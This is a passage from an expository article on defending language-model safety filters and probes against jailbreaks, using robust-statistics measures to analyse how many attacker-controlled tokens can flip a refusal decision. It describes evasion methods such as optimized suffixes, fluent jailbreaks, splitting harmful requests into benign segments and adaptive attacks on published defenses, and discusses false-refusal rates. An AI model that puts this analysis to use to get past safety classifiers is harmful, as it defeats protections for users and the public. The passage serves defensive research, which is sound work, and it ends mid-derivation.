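# Limiting how much any one part of a prompt can sway a language model's safety decision

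## Jailbreaks, tokens and safety decisions

A jailbreak is a prompt built to make a language model answer a request that its safety training should lead it to refuse. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classes jailbreaks as direct prompting attacks, meaning that the attacker is a user of the system who attacks by sending it text. Developers have responded with better safety training and filters. Researchers have also proposed defenses that shrink, mask, delete or outvote suspicious parts of the prompt, so that no single part can determine whether the model refuses.

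Statisticians have long studied a similar problem in robust statistics: how to combine many measurements when some are corrupt. Whether their results apply to prompts depends on how a model processes a prompt and which part of the system produces the refusal.

### From text to weighted averages

Software first splits the text into tokens, each a word or word fragment from a fixed vocabulary. A learned table assigns every token a vector, called its embedding. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, the design behind most current language models. Its English–German translation model had a vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens and embeddings of 512 numbers. The model added a second vector to each embedding to mark the token's position, because nothing else in the design records word order.

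The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a new vector for every position. The important step for present purposes is attention. Each position gets a query, a key and a value, all of them vectors that the layer computes from the position's current vector. To update one position, the layer multiplies that position's query with the key of every token i (a dot product, which it then scales down). This gives a score sᵢ. A function called the softmax turns the n scores into weights:

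aᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ))

The output is the sum of the value vectors with these weights, a₁v₁ + … + aₙvₙ.

Since the weights are positive and add up to one, this is a weighted average, and it can be very lopsided. Suppose 99 tokens have a score of 0 and one has a score of 10. That token receives about 99.6% of the weight, whereas a plain average would give it 1%.

A layer runs several such averages in parallel (eight in the 2017 model), joins the results and adds them to the vector already there. A small network then processes each position separately, so one token can affect the vector at another position only through attention.

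Models that generate text also mask later positions, so a token's vector can depend only on that token and the ones before it. If someone appends text to a request, the vectors at the request's own tokens do not change. Only the vectors at later positions, including the last one, combine information from the request and the added text. The model uses the vector at the last position to compute a probability for every possible first token of the reply.

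### Where the decision happens

A safety decision here is a yes-or-no choice, such as whether to refuse a prompt or answer it, or whether to flag it or let it pass. It can come from the model itself, a separate filter, or a probe on the model's internal vectors.

Safety training makes a model likely to refuse harmful requests. The model has no explicit rule for this, but researchers have found a pattern linked to refusal in its activations, the vectors that its layers compute. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) subtracts the mean activation over harmless prompts from the mean over harmful ones to get a "refusal direction". Removing this direction from the activations suppresses refusals, and adding it induces them. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computes such directions separately for several categories of refusal and argues that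 a single direction does not fully explain refusal. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) studies models that write out intermediate steps before they answer. It extracts one direction from the markers at the end of the prompt and another from the whole reasoning trace, so a defense that only treats the prompt may act before the decision has formed.

A separate filter is a second model that classifies the prompt, the reply or both. Anthropic runs classifiers on every user request to its Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 models, and a less capable model may answer the requests they block. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 describes one model released in two configurations with different levels of safeguards, which is feasible because such safeguards are largely separate from the model. That separation also means a filter only helps where the attacker cannot remove it. Artificial Analysis'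 *Toward a safer future* (2026), which introduces a safety benchmark, tests proprietary models through their makers' own services but runs open-weight models without any filter, since a motivated attacker could run them that way.

The third option, a probe, is a small classifier trained on the model's activations. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe the probes that Google DeepMind developed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The prompt's tokens go through the model as usual. The probe takes the activation xⱼ at each token from a layer near the middle and turns all of them into a single score, and the system flags the prompt if the score exceeds a threshold τ. In the simplest probe, a learned vector w gives each token a score w·xⱼ, and the prompt's score is their mean:

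score = (w·x₁ + … + w·xₙ) / n

The pooling rule is the formula that combines the token scores, here a plain average. Other pooling rules behave quite differently under attack.

Probes add little computation because they use activations the model computes anyway. The best probes that Kramár and colleagues tested performed about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to act as a classifier, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. They also combined the two, using the probe for clear cases and sending the uncertain ones, about 8%, to the language model. The combination made fewer errors than either alone, though the error bars are wide. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system at Anthropic, in which a probe screens all traffic and a second stage, which joins a probe to a separate classifier, examines whatever the first stage flags. Attributing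 the decision to one component is a bit artificial in a system like that.

### False refusal and unsafe compliance

A system can go wrong by refusing a harmless request (false refusal) or by answering a harmful one (unsafe compliance). Any defense can eliminate unsafe compliance by refusing everything. In *SmoothLLM*, a paper on one of the voting defenses, Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) therefore require a defense to avoid needless conservatism as well as stop attacks. Artificial Analysis scores models on both errors for the same reason. It gives more weight to refusing harmful requests because its benchmark covers harms that almost everyone condemns.

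For a given filter, a threshold that blocks more harmful requests also blocks more harmless ones. Anthropic describes a "safety margin" of requests that are probably fine but that its classifiers block, and it made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

The tradeoff between false refusal and harmful compliance is much less visible across different models. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) reports that the two were almost uncorrelated (r = −0.032) in an audit of 21 models, whose false refusal rates ranged from 0.26% to 40.70%. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation is roughly −0.46 to 0.41, so a moderate correlation in either direction is still possible.

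An experiment in *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) gives better evidence that false refusals and harmful compliance can change independently. The experiment removed the statement of refusal from the example replies used in safety training but kept the explanation of why a request is a problem. False refusals fell, and harmful compliance did not consistently rise on any of four jailbreak benchmarks.

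Defenses that alter prompts alter harmless ones too, so a low attack success rate means little without a figure for the effect on ordinary users. Filters, at least, can keep that effect small. The system that Cunningham and colleagues built flagged 0.05% of production traffic, compared with 0.38% for its predecessor. Some of those flags were presumably correct, so the share of traffic flagged in error is even lower.

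### Where the harmful content sits

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) made the optimized suffix widely known. An automated search chooses the tokens at certain positions, usually at the end of the prompt, and leaves the rest unchanged. Robey and colleagues write such a prompt as [G; S], where G is the harmful request and S is the suffix. G is in plain words, and a safety-trained model given G alone would probably refuse. S is usually unreadable and contains nothing harmful, but it is the part that defeats the refusal. A defense that can weaken or delete S leaves the model with a request it was trained to refuse.

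Unreadable text is easy to spot, but attackers can avoid producing it. NIST notes that a search for attack text can limit how improbable the text looks to a language model.

A fluent jailbreak is written in ordinary language and works through its meaning. NIST sorts hand-made attacks by the weakness they exploit. Some set the model's training to follow instructions against its training to be safe, for instance through role-play. Others put the request in a form the model can understand but its safety training did not cover. In a fluent jailbreak, the same sentences often carry both the harmful content and the persuasion. A defense that deletes one of these sentences may leave an attack that still works, or it may delete the request itself and leave the model nothing harmful to refuse.

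Some attacks fall between these two kinds. Cunningham and colleagues report that testers got past Anthropic's earlier filters by splitting a harmful request into segments that each looked benign. The filters had judged inputs and outputs separately, on the assumption that the harm would be recognizable in one or the other. The attacks also made the model's answers worse. Two attacks of this type lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other. The gap between the two results worried the researchers, who expect attackers to find versions that reduce accuracy less.

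### Measuring attacks

The usual measure is the attack success rate. In the notation of Robey and colleagues, a function JB takes the value 1 if a response is objectionable and 0 if it is not. For m pairs of a request and a suffix,

ASR = (1/m) × Σ JB(LLM([Gⱼ; Sⱼ]))

which is the share of the pairs that obtain the harmful answer. The result depends on who or what computes JB. Researchers have used a search for a set phrase in the reply, a second language model, a trained classifier and human judges, and these can disagree about the same reply.

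The success rate also depends on what counts as an attempt. If each try succeeds 1% of the time and the tries are independent, an attacker who tries 300 times has about a 95% chance of at least one success. Partly for this reason, red teams testing deployed systems tend to use other measures. Cunningham and colleagues counted 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the older Anthropic system and 2 in 226,000 against one successor. They also recorded how many hours each universal jailbreak took to find.

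An attack success rate describes a particular attacker, and attackers differ first of all in their access. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, distinguish three levels:

- **White-box:** the attacker has the model's parameters and internal states and can compute gradients, which show how a small change in the input would change the output.
- **Black-box with scores:** the attacker can send any input and receives the probabilities that the model assigns to possible outputs.
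- **Black-box, generation only:** the attacker receives only the final text or label.

NIST adds a gray-box range for partial knowledge, such as knowing a model's architecture but not its parameters.

In a transfer attack, an attacker without white-box access to the target builds the attack on a different model and replays it on the target. Open-weight models make this practical because anyone can compute gradients on them. In papers on defenses, the term also covers attacks built against the undefended model and replayed on the defended one. Disrupting such an attack is weak evidence of security, because the attack was designed without the defense in mind.

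An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the defense. Even an attacker who sees only the model's final text may have read the paper that describes the defense. Security researchers normally assume that attackers know how a defense works, because they think a system should stay secure even when its design is public. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defenses with adaptive attacks and found success rates above 90% for most of them, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero. Even a white-box test can mislead if the defense only makes the gradients that the attack relies on less useful, a failure known as obfuscated gradients.

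### How far can r tokens move the decision?

Suppose an attacker controls r of the n tokens in a prompt x. The system computes a score s(x) and refuses if the score exceeds τ. Let Δ be the largest change in the score that the attacker can cause by changing those r tokens. If Δ is smaller than the distance between s(x) and τ, the attacker cannot change the decision. A proof that this holds for a given prompt is called a certificate.

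The averaging probe limits how far an attacker's tokens can move the mean score, but the limit is weaker if those tokens also change other tokens' scores. If every token's score lies between −1 and 1, replacing r of the n scores can move the mean by at most 2r/n, so an attacker with 20 tokens out of 100 could move it by at most 0.4. This assumes that the other 80 scores stay the same. Through attention, however, any position after a controlled token can take in that token's value vector, so r corrupt tokens can produce many more than r corrupt scores. A corrupt token near the beginning of a prompt can affect almost every position, while a suffix at the end has few positions after it. Influence functions and breakdown points, the standard statistical measures of how much bad data can move an estimate, assume that corrupting one data point does not change the others.

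It is also unclear what r should be. In a chat the user writes the whole message, so an attacker literally controls every token outside the developer's instructions. When the attacker adds an optimized suffix, it is still reasonable to count only the suffix, because the request remains in plain words and the model would refuse it without the suffix. But an attacker who writes a fluent jailbreak can reword the whole message, so r is close to n and a robust method may have no clean majority of tokens to rely on.

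## What influence functions and breakdown points say about a yes-or-no decision

Suppose for now that an attacker's tokens leave the scores of all the other tokens unchanged. We can then treat a prompt as a list of n token scores, x₁ to xₙ, some of them possibly corrupt, which the pooling rule combines into one score. Statisticians call this problem estimating location, or finding the center of a set of measurements. They have two main measures of how badly corrupt data can mislead an estimate. The influence function gives the effect of a very small amount of bad data, and the breakdown point gives the smallest fraction of bad data that can make the estimate worthless. Both were meant for estimates that can take any value, not for a yes-or-no safety decision.

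### Five estimators of the center

The mean weights every value equally. The median is the middle value, or the average of the two middle values if n is even. A trimmed mean discards a fixed share of the values at each end, say the lowest and highest 10%, and averages the rest.

Many other estimators are M-estimators, which choose the T that minimizes a summed penalty ρ(x₁ − T) + … + ρ(xₙ − T). A squared penalty gives the mean, and an absolute-value penalty gives the median. The weighted average in attention minimizes a weighted sum of squared penalties, and the ProTransformer defense replaces that penalty. Huber's *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter* (1992, a reprint of a 1964 paper) looked for the most robust estimators when normally distributed data are partly contaminated, and found ones that lie between the mean and the median.

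The Huber estimator uses the squared penalty up to a distance c from T and a penalty that grows only linearly beyond it. Setting the derivative of the summed penalty to zero gives the condition

ψ(x₁ − T) + … + ψ(xₙ − T) = 0

where ψ(u) equals u between −c and c and stays at −c or c outside that range. A value a thousand units away therefore pulls on the estimate exactly as hard as a value at distance c.

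Some M-estimators give distant values no weight. Tukey's biweight has ψ(u) = u(1 − u²/c²)² up to distance c and ψ(u) = 0 beyond it. Statisticians call such estimators redescending because a value's influence rises with distance and then falls to zero.

### The effect of a little bad data

The influence function comes from Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, who treated it as essentially the first derivative of an estimator. Let F be the distribution of the clean data, and mix in a small share ε of data that all have the value z (written δ_z). Then

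IF(z) = limit, as ε → 0, of [T((1 − ε)F + εδ_z) − T(F)] / ε

so a small share ε of bad data at z moves the estimate by about ε × IF(z).

For clean data centered on 0, the influence function of the mean at a point z is z, which grows without limit. For the median it is +1/(2f(0)) for any positive z and −1/(2f(0)) for any negative z, where f(0) is the density of the clean data at the center, so it depends only on which side of the center z is on. The influence functions of the trimmed mean and the Huber estimator are proportional to z near the center and constant farther out, and the biweight's returns to zero far from the center.

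Two numbers summarize these curves. The gross-error sensitivity is the largest absolute value of IF(z), and measures the worst effect a small amount of bad data can have. The local-shift sensitivity is the largest value of |IF(y) − IF(z)| / |y − z|, and measures the effect, per unit moved, of moving a data point slightly. The table gives both for clean data with a standard normal distribution and a known spread, and also gives the breakdown point for n values.

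| Estimator | Gross-error sensitivity | Local-shift sensitivity | Breakdown point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | unlimited | 1 | 1/n |
| Median | 1.25 | unlimited | about 1/2 |
| Trimmed mean, 10% from each end | 1.60 | 1.25 | just over 1/10 |
| Huber estimator, c = 1.28 | 1.60 | 1.25 | about 1/2 |
| Tukey's biweight, c = 4.685 | 1.77 | 1.32 | about 0.47 |

The median's local-shift sensitivity is infinite because its influence function jumps at the center. With nine scores, four at +1, four at −1 and one at 0.1, moving the 0.1 score to −0.1 shifts the median by the full 0.2 but the mean by only about 0.02.

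An influence function is a derivative, so it doesn't show how an estimator behaves under heavier corruption. The trimmed mean and the Huber estimator in the table have identical influence functions, but with 100 values, an attacker who controls 11 of them can move the trimmed mean anywhere, while the Huber estimator stays within bounds until about half the values are corrupt.

### The fraction that makes an estimate worthless

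Davies and Gather (2005), in *Breakdown and Groups*, credit the finite-sample breakdown point to a 1983 paper by Donoho and Huber. For a sample x of n values it is

(1/n) × the smallest k for which |T(x) − T(y)| has no upper limit

where y can be any sample that differs from x in at most k values. One bad value is enough for the mean. The median needs ⌊(n + 1)/2⌋ of them, where the brackets mean rounding down, as Davies and Gather (2007), in *The Breakdown Point*, note. A trimmed mean that discards g values at each end needs g + 1. Huber (1984), in *Finite Sample Breakdown of M- and P-Estimators*, proved that the breakdown point is 1/2 for M-estimators with a symmetric penalty whose ψ is bounded and never decreases, which includes the Huber estimator.

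Redescending estimators are more complicated. In a comment published with Davies and Gather's 2005 paper, David Tyler gives Huber's formula for penalties that level off, as the biweight's does. Scale the penalty so that its maximum is 1, and let A be the smallest summed penalty that the n clean values allow. An attacker now adds m values in a tight cluster very far away. If the estimate stays with the clean data, the total penalty is A + m, because each added value costs 1. If it moves to the cluster, the total is n, because each clean value costs 1. The estimate moves once m reaches about n − A, when the corrupt share of the enlarged sample is

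(1 − A/n) / (2 − A/n)

For tightly grouped clean data, A is close to 0 and the share is close to 1/2. For normal data and the biweight in the table, A/n is about 0.12, which gives a share of 0.47.

Tyler points out that, oddly, increasing c raises the breakdown point toward 1/2 even though it makes the estimator more like the mean. This happens because a cluster that moves far enough away always ends up outside the window. The formula describes only what happens when bad values go to infinity. An attacker who keeps the bad values inside the window can still move the estimate much as those values would move a mean.

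An estimator is translation equivariant if adding a constant to every value adds the same constant to the estimate. No such estimator can have a breakdown point much above one half. Davies and Gather prove a general version of this limit and illustrate it with six numbers: 1.5, 1.8 and 1.3, then the same three with a large λ added. Either group of three could be the clean one, and any estimate is far from at least one group.

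### Breakdown for something with two values

The definition of the breakdown point requires that two estimates can be arbitrarily far apart. A yes-or-no output has only two values, so no corruption can move it without limit. Taken literally, the definition implies that a filter never breaks down, even if a single token can flip its decision.

Bounded scores have the same problem. Davies and Gather take an ordinary least-squares estimate, which one bad value can ruin, and cut it off at −n and n. The result can't exceed n in size, so its breakdown point is 1. Xuming He, in another comment on the paper, calls such constructions mathematically legitimate but contrary to the spirit of the idea. An estimate that always has the same value also never breaks down, just like a safety filter that flags every prompt.

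Statistical tests are a better model for a filter because a test also ends in a yes-or-no decision, either rejecting or accepting a starting assumption called the null hypothesis. In *Test Resistance* (1977), Ylvisaker asks what share of the observations is enough to force a rejection regardless of the rest, and what share is enough to force an acceptance. The two shares can be very different.

*Breakdown Robustness of Tests* (He, Simpson and Portnoy, 1990) sets out two functions that He had used to study tests in the thesis *Contributions to the theory of statistical breakdown* (1989). The level breakdown function gives the amount of contamination that can make data from the null hypothesis look like data from a given alternative. The power breakdown function gives the amount that can make data from a given alternative look like data from the null. If the null hypothesis is that a prompt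 is harmless, a jailbreak attacks the test's power, and a false refusal is a failure of its level.

Because these are functions rather than single numbers, they can show that a blatantly harmful prompt takes more corruption to disguise than a borderline one. A test can also be hard to corrupt in one direction and easy in the other. *Bounded influence and high breakdown point testing procedures in linear models* (1994) reports that one standard type of test has a high breakdown point for level but not for power. For a filter, that would mean an attacker has trouble causing false refusals but can easily get a harmful prompt through. The paper also reports that small modifications to the test can fix this.

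Hannu Oja proposes another definition of breakdown in the discussion of Davies and Gather's paper. An estimate has broken down if the set of outputs that s corrupt values could produce is the same for every sample, because the output then carries no information about the clean data. For a filter, this means that an attacker who controls s tokens can get either decision from any prompt. Davies and Gather object that Oja's definition ignores how far the estimate moves, which robust statistics is meant to measure. For example, an error of ten years in a life expectancy is worse than an error of one. This objection matters little for a filter, because every wrong decision is equally far from the right one.

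All of these measures except the power and level functions describe the rule as a whole. To judge one prompt, it is simpler to count directly. The decision resistance of a prompt x to an outcome d is

(1/n) × the smallest k for which changing k tokens of x can produce d

For a prompt that the filter flags, this is the smallest fraction that an attacker must control to get it passed.

The limit of one half has a counterpart here that holds for any deterministic filter, however it combines the tokens. Suppose the filter flags a prompt x and passes a prompt y, both n tokens long. If x needs a changes before it passes and y needs b changes before the filter flags it, then a + b can be at most n + 1. If the sum were larger, one could copy a − 1 tokens of y into x at the same positions. The result would differ from x in too few places to pass and from y in too few places to be flagged, but the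 filter must either pass it or flag it.

A filter can make some harmful prompts very hard to disguise, but only if harmless prompts are correspondingly easy to turn into flagged ones. For example, consider a rule that flags a prompt when at least k of its n tokens score above 0. If all n tokens score above 0, an attacker has to change n − k + 1 of them to get the prompt passed. If none do, k changes get it flagged. Under a majority rule, both numbers are about n/2. Under maximum pooling, where k = 1, the attacker has to change all n tokens to get the first prompt passed but only one to get the second flagged.

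### Ten tokens and a threshold of zero

Suppose a filter flags a prompt when its pooled score exceeds 0. A harmful prompt has ten tokens, seven with a score of +1 and three with −1. An attacker lowers the score of one +1 token to −10, then does the same to a second. The pooled scores below use the same settings as the earlier table.

| Pooling rule | No change | One token at −10 | Two tokens at −10 |
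|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.40 | −0.70 | −1.80 |
| Median | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.50 | 0.25 | −1.13 |
| Huber estimator | 0.45 | 0.19 | −0.07 |
| Tukey's biweight | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

Changing one token is enough to get the prompt past a filter that uses the mean. A filter that uses the median still flags the prompt after one change but not after two. At that point five scores are positive and five are negative, and the median is exactly 0, while the filter requires more than 0. The median's breakdown point for ten values is 5/10, but its decision resistance on this prompt is only 2/10. The two differ because the breakdown point is based on how many changes could send the median to infinity, while the attacker only has to bring it down to the threshold.

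The biweight's decision resistance is also 2/10, because two tokens at −2 are close enough to count and bring it below 0. It seems to do best against tokens at −10 only because it gives values that far away no weight. Testing only extreme values would overstate the resistance of any rule that ignores them.

The mean does badly here because one token can have a score of −10. If every score is limited to between −1 and 1, each change lowers the mean by at most 0.2, so the attacker needs two changes, as with the median. In this example, limiting the scores protects the decision as well as replacing the mean with the median would.

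Some robust rules also need to estimate the spread of the scores to decide which ones are distant, and this estimate can itself break down. A common choice is the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the scores from their median. Davies and Gather (2007) give a sample of eleven values, five of them identical, in which changing one value makes this measure zero. If all eleven values are different, it takes five changes. In the ten-token prompt, the measure is zero without any changes because seven of the scores are the same.

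### When the evidence is in the minority

Even with no attacker and nothing corrupt, a prompt might have two tokens that score +8 and eight that score −1. The filter flags this prompt if it uses the mean, which is 0.8, but passes it if it uses the median, which is −1.

The median gives the right decision if the two high scores are mistakes. But they may well come from the two words that name a weapon in an otherwise ordinary message, in which case the median discards the only evidence of harm. The Huber estimator and the biweight also pass this prompt. The trimmed mean barely flags it, at 0.125, and would pass it if it discarded two values at each end instead of one.

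Robust estimators follow the majority because statisticians usually want to know about the bulk of the data. Tyler notes that this has caused confusion in computer vision, where the researcher may be looking for a compact minority of the data. Davies and Gather likewise describe a signal made up of a few points very close to a straight line, which may be detectable even if 99% of the data are noise. A harmful request inside a long harmless text is more like this signal than like a measurement error.

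Choosing a different clipping level c doesn't solve the problem. The Huber estimator exceeds 0 exactly when the clipped scores add up to more than 0. In the prompt with seven tokens at +1, after the attacker has set one of them to −10, the clipped sum is 3 − c for any c from 1 to 10, so the filter still flags the prompt only if c is below 3. In the prompt with two tokens at +8, the clipped sum is 2c − 8 for any c from 1 to 8, so the filter flags it only if c is above 4. Assuming that both prompts are harmful, no single c gives the right answer for both, because a limit low enough to keep the corrupt token from outweighing the evidence of harm in the first also keeps the two +8 tokens from outweighing the other tokens in the second.

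If the filter clipped only the negative scores, say at −1, it would flag both prompts. But a single token at +10 among nine at −1 would also trigger it, so a harmless prompt with one alarming word might be refused. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how often ordinary prompts contain such words, which would have to be measured.

The mean does not solve the problem either, because harmless text lowers it. With two tokens at +8 and sixteen at −1, the mean is 0 and the prompt passes.

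### Small shifts that add up

A bounded influence function limits each corrupt token's effect on the score, but these effects add up. If the score exceeds the threshold by a margin m and the gross-error sensitivity is γ, an attacker must corrupt a share of roughly m/γ of the tokens to flip the decision. Hampel's rule of thumb, given in a comment on Davies and Gather's paper, is that such extrapolations are very accurate up to about a quarter of the breakdown point and still usable somewhat beyond half of it.

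Suppose the token scores of a long harmful prompt are normally distributed around 0.1 with a standard deviation of 1, and the filter uses the median with a threshold of 0. The approximation puts the corrupt share needed to change the decision at 0.1/1.25, or 8%. The exact figure for an attacker who adds very low-scoring tokens is 7.4% of the finished prompt. An attacker who can replace tokens that score above 0 needs to replace only 4%. The median's breakdown point is one half in every case.

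A test or estimate can have a high breakdown point and very poor local stability. *A local breakdown property of robust tests in linear regression*, by He, studies the breakdown slope, which measures how much contamination a test or estimate tolerates close to the null hypothesis. In linear regression, every estimate that depends only on the residuals (the differences between the observed and fitted values) has a slope of zero, even if its breakdown point is one half. In his comment on the 2005 paper, He writes that there is usually no good reason to aim for the highest possible breakdown point, which must be balanced against local stability and other qualities.

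An attacker may also change every token a little rather than a few tokens a lot. If every score falls by 0.1, the mean, the median, the trimmed mean, the Huber estimator and the biweight all fall by exactly 0.1, because all five are translation equivariant. The shift creates no new outliers to trim or clip. A jailbreak that rewords a whole request in slightly more innocent language could have this effect, and robust pooling would not protect against it.

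### Assumptions that prompts violate

A 1973 survey by Hampel lists the kinds of error that robust statistics is meant to handle, including rounding, wrong decimal points, copying mistakes and measurements from a different population. An attacker is more deliberate, but the breakdown point already allows for this by assuming the worst possible values. The main difficulty is what the theory assumes about the rest of the data.

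Location estimators treat their data as exchangeable, meaning that the order carries no information, but word order matters in a prompt. Even if a probe's scores reflect word order, a pooling rule that ignores the order of the scores gives the same result whether three high scores come from one phrase or from three unrelated places.

The theory also assumes that most of the tokens are clean, which may not be true of a fluent jailbreak. Even when the harmful request stays in plain words, the attacker can add text to the prompt, whereas a laboratory experimenter fixes the sample size. In the prompt with seven tokens at +1 and three at −1, adding four tokens at −1 brings the median to 0. With a breakdown point of one half, the attacker may therefore need to add no more than one token for each token of the request.

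The assumption that corrupting one value leaves the others unchanged also fails for time series. In their comment on Davies and Gather's paper, Marc Genton and André Lucas consider a series in which each value depends on the one before, so a bad value enters the calculation twice, once as an outcome and once as a predictor. Under their broader definition, an estimate breaks down when it no longer carries information about the clean data. An estimator called least median of squares has a breakdown point of 50% in simple regression but only 22.1% in their time series. Another, deepest regression, stays at 50%, so the drop depends on the estimator as well as on the dependence between values.

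In a language model, one token can affect many more than two scores. Suppose a prompt of 100 tokens has 70 scores of +1 and 30 of −1. An attacker must change 20 scores to reduce the median to 0. If each token the attacker controls turns its own score and four others negative, four tokens are enough, and the decision resistance falls from 20% to 4%. An attacker who only appends text can't do this, because appended text doesn't change the earlier scores.

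## Earlier defenses for images and graphs, and what adaptive tests did to them

Researchers tried to limit how much any one part of an input could sway image and graph models before they tried this with prompts. Some smoothed or masked suspicious regions of an image, and others replaced the averages inside a network with robust ones. Most of these defenses did well in their first tests but much worse against adaptive attacks. The reasons for this drop matter for prompts too, because transformers also compute averages in many layers and attackers also use gradients to optimize suffixes.

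### Gradients that mislead the evaluator

A white-box attacker usually changes the input in many small steps. At each step, the attacker computes the gradient of the model's error with respect to the input, then moves the input in the direction that increases the error. If a defense makes the gradient useless, the search fails and the defense looks strong, even though many inputs may still fool the model.

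Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, gave this problem its name. They distinguish three kinds of obfuscated gradients:

- **Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong, because the defense contains a step without a useful derivative (such as rounding) or causes numerical errors.
- **Stochastic gradients** change from one run to the next, because the defense randomizes the input or the network.
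- **Vanishing or exploding gradients** shrink to almost nothing or grow out of control, often because the defense runs a network many times in a row and feeds each output into the next run.

Prompt defenses can have the same problems. Deleting every token that scores below a cutoff shatters the gradient, and voting over randomly altered copies of the prompt makes it stochastic.

The paper also lists five warning signs that a gradient attack has failed for the wrong reason:

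- An attack that takes a single step does better than one that takes many.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack.
- An attack that may change the input without limit still fails on some inputs.
- Random search finds successful inputs where the gradient attack finds none.
- Allowing larger changes does not raise the success rate.

None of these five signs should appear if the attack works properly. For example, a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so a white-box attack that does worse must be a poor one. Their absence proves little, since the authors warn that the list may not cover every case.

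An evaluator can test a defense with a non-differentiable step by running the defense unchanged to get its output, but using a smooth approximation of that step to compute the gradient. If the step returns something close to its input, as noise removal does, the approximation can return its input unchanged. For a randomized defense, the evaluator averages the gradient over many random draws. The evaluator uses these gradients only to search for an attack, which counts as successful only if it defeats the original defense.

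Athalye and colleagues applied this approach to nine defenses from the machine learning conference ICLR 2018 whose developers claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The attacks defeated six completely, leaving accuracies between 0% and 9%, and succeeded 45% of the time against the seventh. The other two trained the model on attacked examples, and the researchers could not reduce the robustness claimed for either.

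One of the broken defenses, thermometer encoding, replaced each pixel value with a string of ones and zeros. Combined with training on attacked examples, it had a reported accuracy of 80% under white-box attack on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. In the original tests, examples transferred from another model reduced accuracy to 67%, which was a warning sign. The new attack reduced it to 30%. The same kind of training without the encoding gives about 50%, so the encoding apparently made the model less robust, probably because it weakened the attack used during training.

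Another defense randomly resized and padded each image. Its developers considered an attack over a larger set of random choices computationally impossible, and their strongest attack left accuracy at 32.8%. Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to zero by averaging over the random choices.

### Smoothing and masking suspicious patches

The attacks on those nine defenses could change every pixel slightly. An adversarial patch is more like an optimized suffix, because the attacker can change the pixels in one small region however they like but can't touch the rest. A sticker on a stop sign is a physical example.

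Two early defenses tried to find the patch and weaken it. Local gradient smoothing, which Naseer and colleagues proposed in 2019, starts from the observation that pixel values tend to change sharply inside adversarial patches. It replaces each pixel x with

x × (1 − λg(x))

where g(x) measures how sharply the image changes at that pixel, after normalization and a threshold, and λ sets the strength of the smoothing. This is downweighting applied to pixels. Digital watermarking, which Hayes proposed in 2018, computes how strongly each pixel affects the classification error and masks areas where many pixels have large values. It reduced accuracy on unattacked images by 12%.

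Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, re-tested both on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes. They used the same networks as the original papers and allowed patches only in the corners. After roughly reproducing the reported results, they repeated the attack with the defense included in the gradient calculation. The table shows the remaining accuracy. The smallest patch covers about 2% of the image.

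| Defense | Attack | 42 × 42 pixels | 52 × 52 | 60 × 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local gradient smoothing | ignores the defense | 78% | 75% | 71% |
| Local gradient smoothing | accounts for it | 14% | 5% | 3% |
| Digital watermarking | ignores the defense | 56% | 49% | 45% |
| Digital watermarking | accounts for it | 13% | 8% | 5% |

Naseer and colleagues had claimed that their defense resisted Athalye and colleagues' approximation method. Chiang and colleagues did not need that method to attack the defense, because the smoothing formula alone provided enough gradient information, even though the thresholding step has no useful derivative.

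Both defenses relied on a side effect of how attackers had made patches until then. Sharp pixel changes are common in patches when attackers have no reason to avoid them, but a patch doesn't need them to fool a classifier. Where pixels change gradually, g(x) is close to zero and the formula leaves them at nearly full weight. A prompt defense that looks for improbable text or unusually influential tokens could fail the same way if an attack can work without that trait.

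Chiang and colleagues then developed the first certified defense against patches. For a given patch location, every pixel inside the patch could have any value from 0 to 1, while the pixels outside have known values. The method passes these ranges through the network layer by layer and gets a range for each class score. If the lowest possible score of the correct class exceeds the highest possible score of every other class, no patch at that location can change the answer. An image is certified only if this holds for every location, and checking them all takes over a thousand calculations for a 32 × 32 image. The ranges widen from layer to layer, so the network needs special training to keep them narrow enough to be useful.

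### Robust averages in graph networks

A graph neural network classifies the nodes of a graph. In a citation graph, the nodes are papers, the edges are citations, and the task is to predict each paper's topic. Each layer computes a node's new vector from a weighted sum of its own vector and its neighbors' vectors. This resembles attention, except that in the simplest networks the weights come from the edges. An attacker who adds an edge adds a value to this sum, and one extreme value can move the sum as far as the attacker likes.

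Geisler, Zügner and Günnemann (2020), in *Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation*, replaced the sum with an estimator called the Soft Medoid. The medoid of a set of points is the point with the smallest total distance to the others, which generalizes the median to vectors. Picking a single point gives a network little gradient to learn from, so the Soft Medoid takes a weighted average of all of them. Point xᵢ has a weight proportional to

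exp(−Dᵢ / T), where Dᵢ = ‖x₁ − xᵢ‖ + … + ‖xₙ − xᵢ‖

and the weights add up to one. As the temperature T approaches zero, the result approaches the medoid, and as T grows it approaches the mean.

For any finite T, the breakdown point is about one half, the same as for the median. The argument is easiest to see if all the clean points are at 0 and the attacker puts m of the n points at distance p. A clean point then has a total distance of mp and a corrupt point one of (n − m)p. The weight of a corrupt point, divided by that of a clean point, is

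exp(−(n − 2m)p / T)

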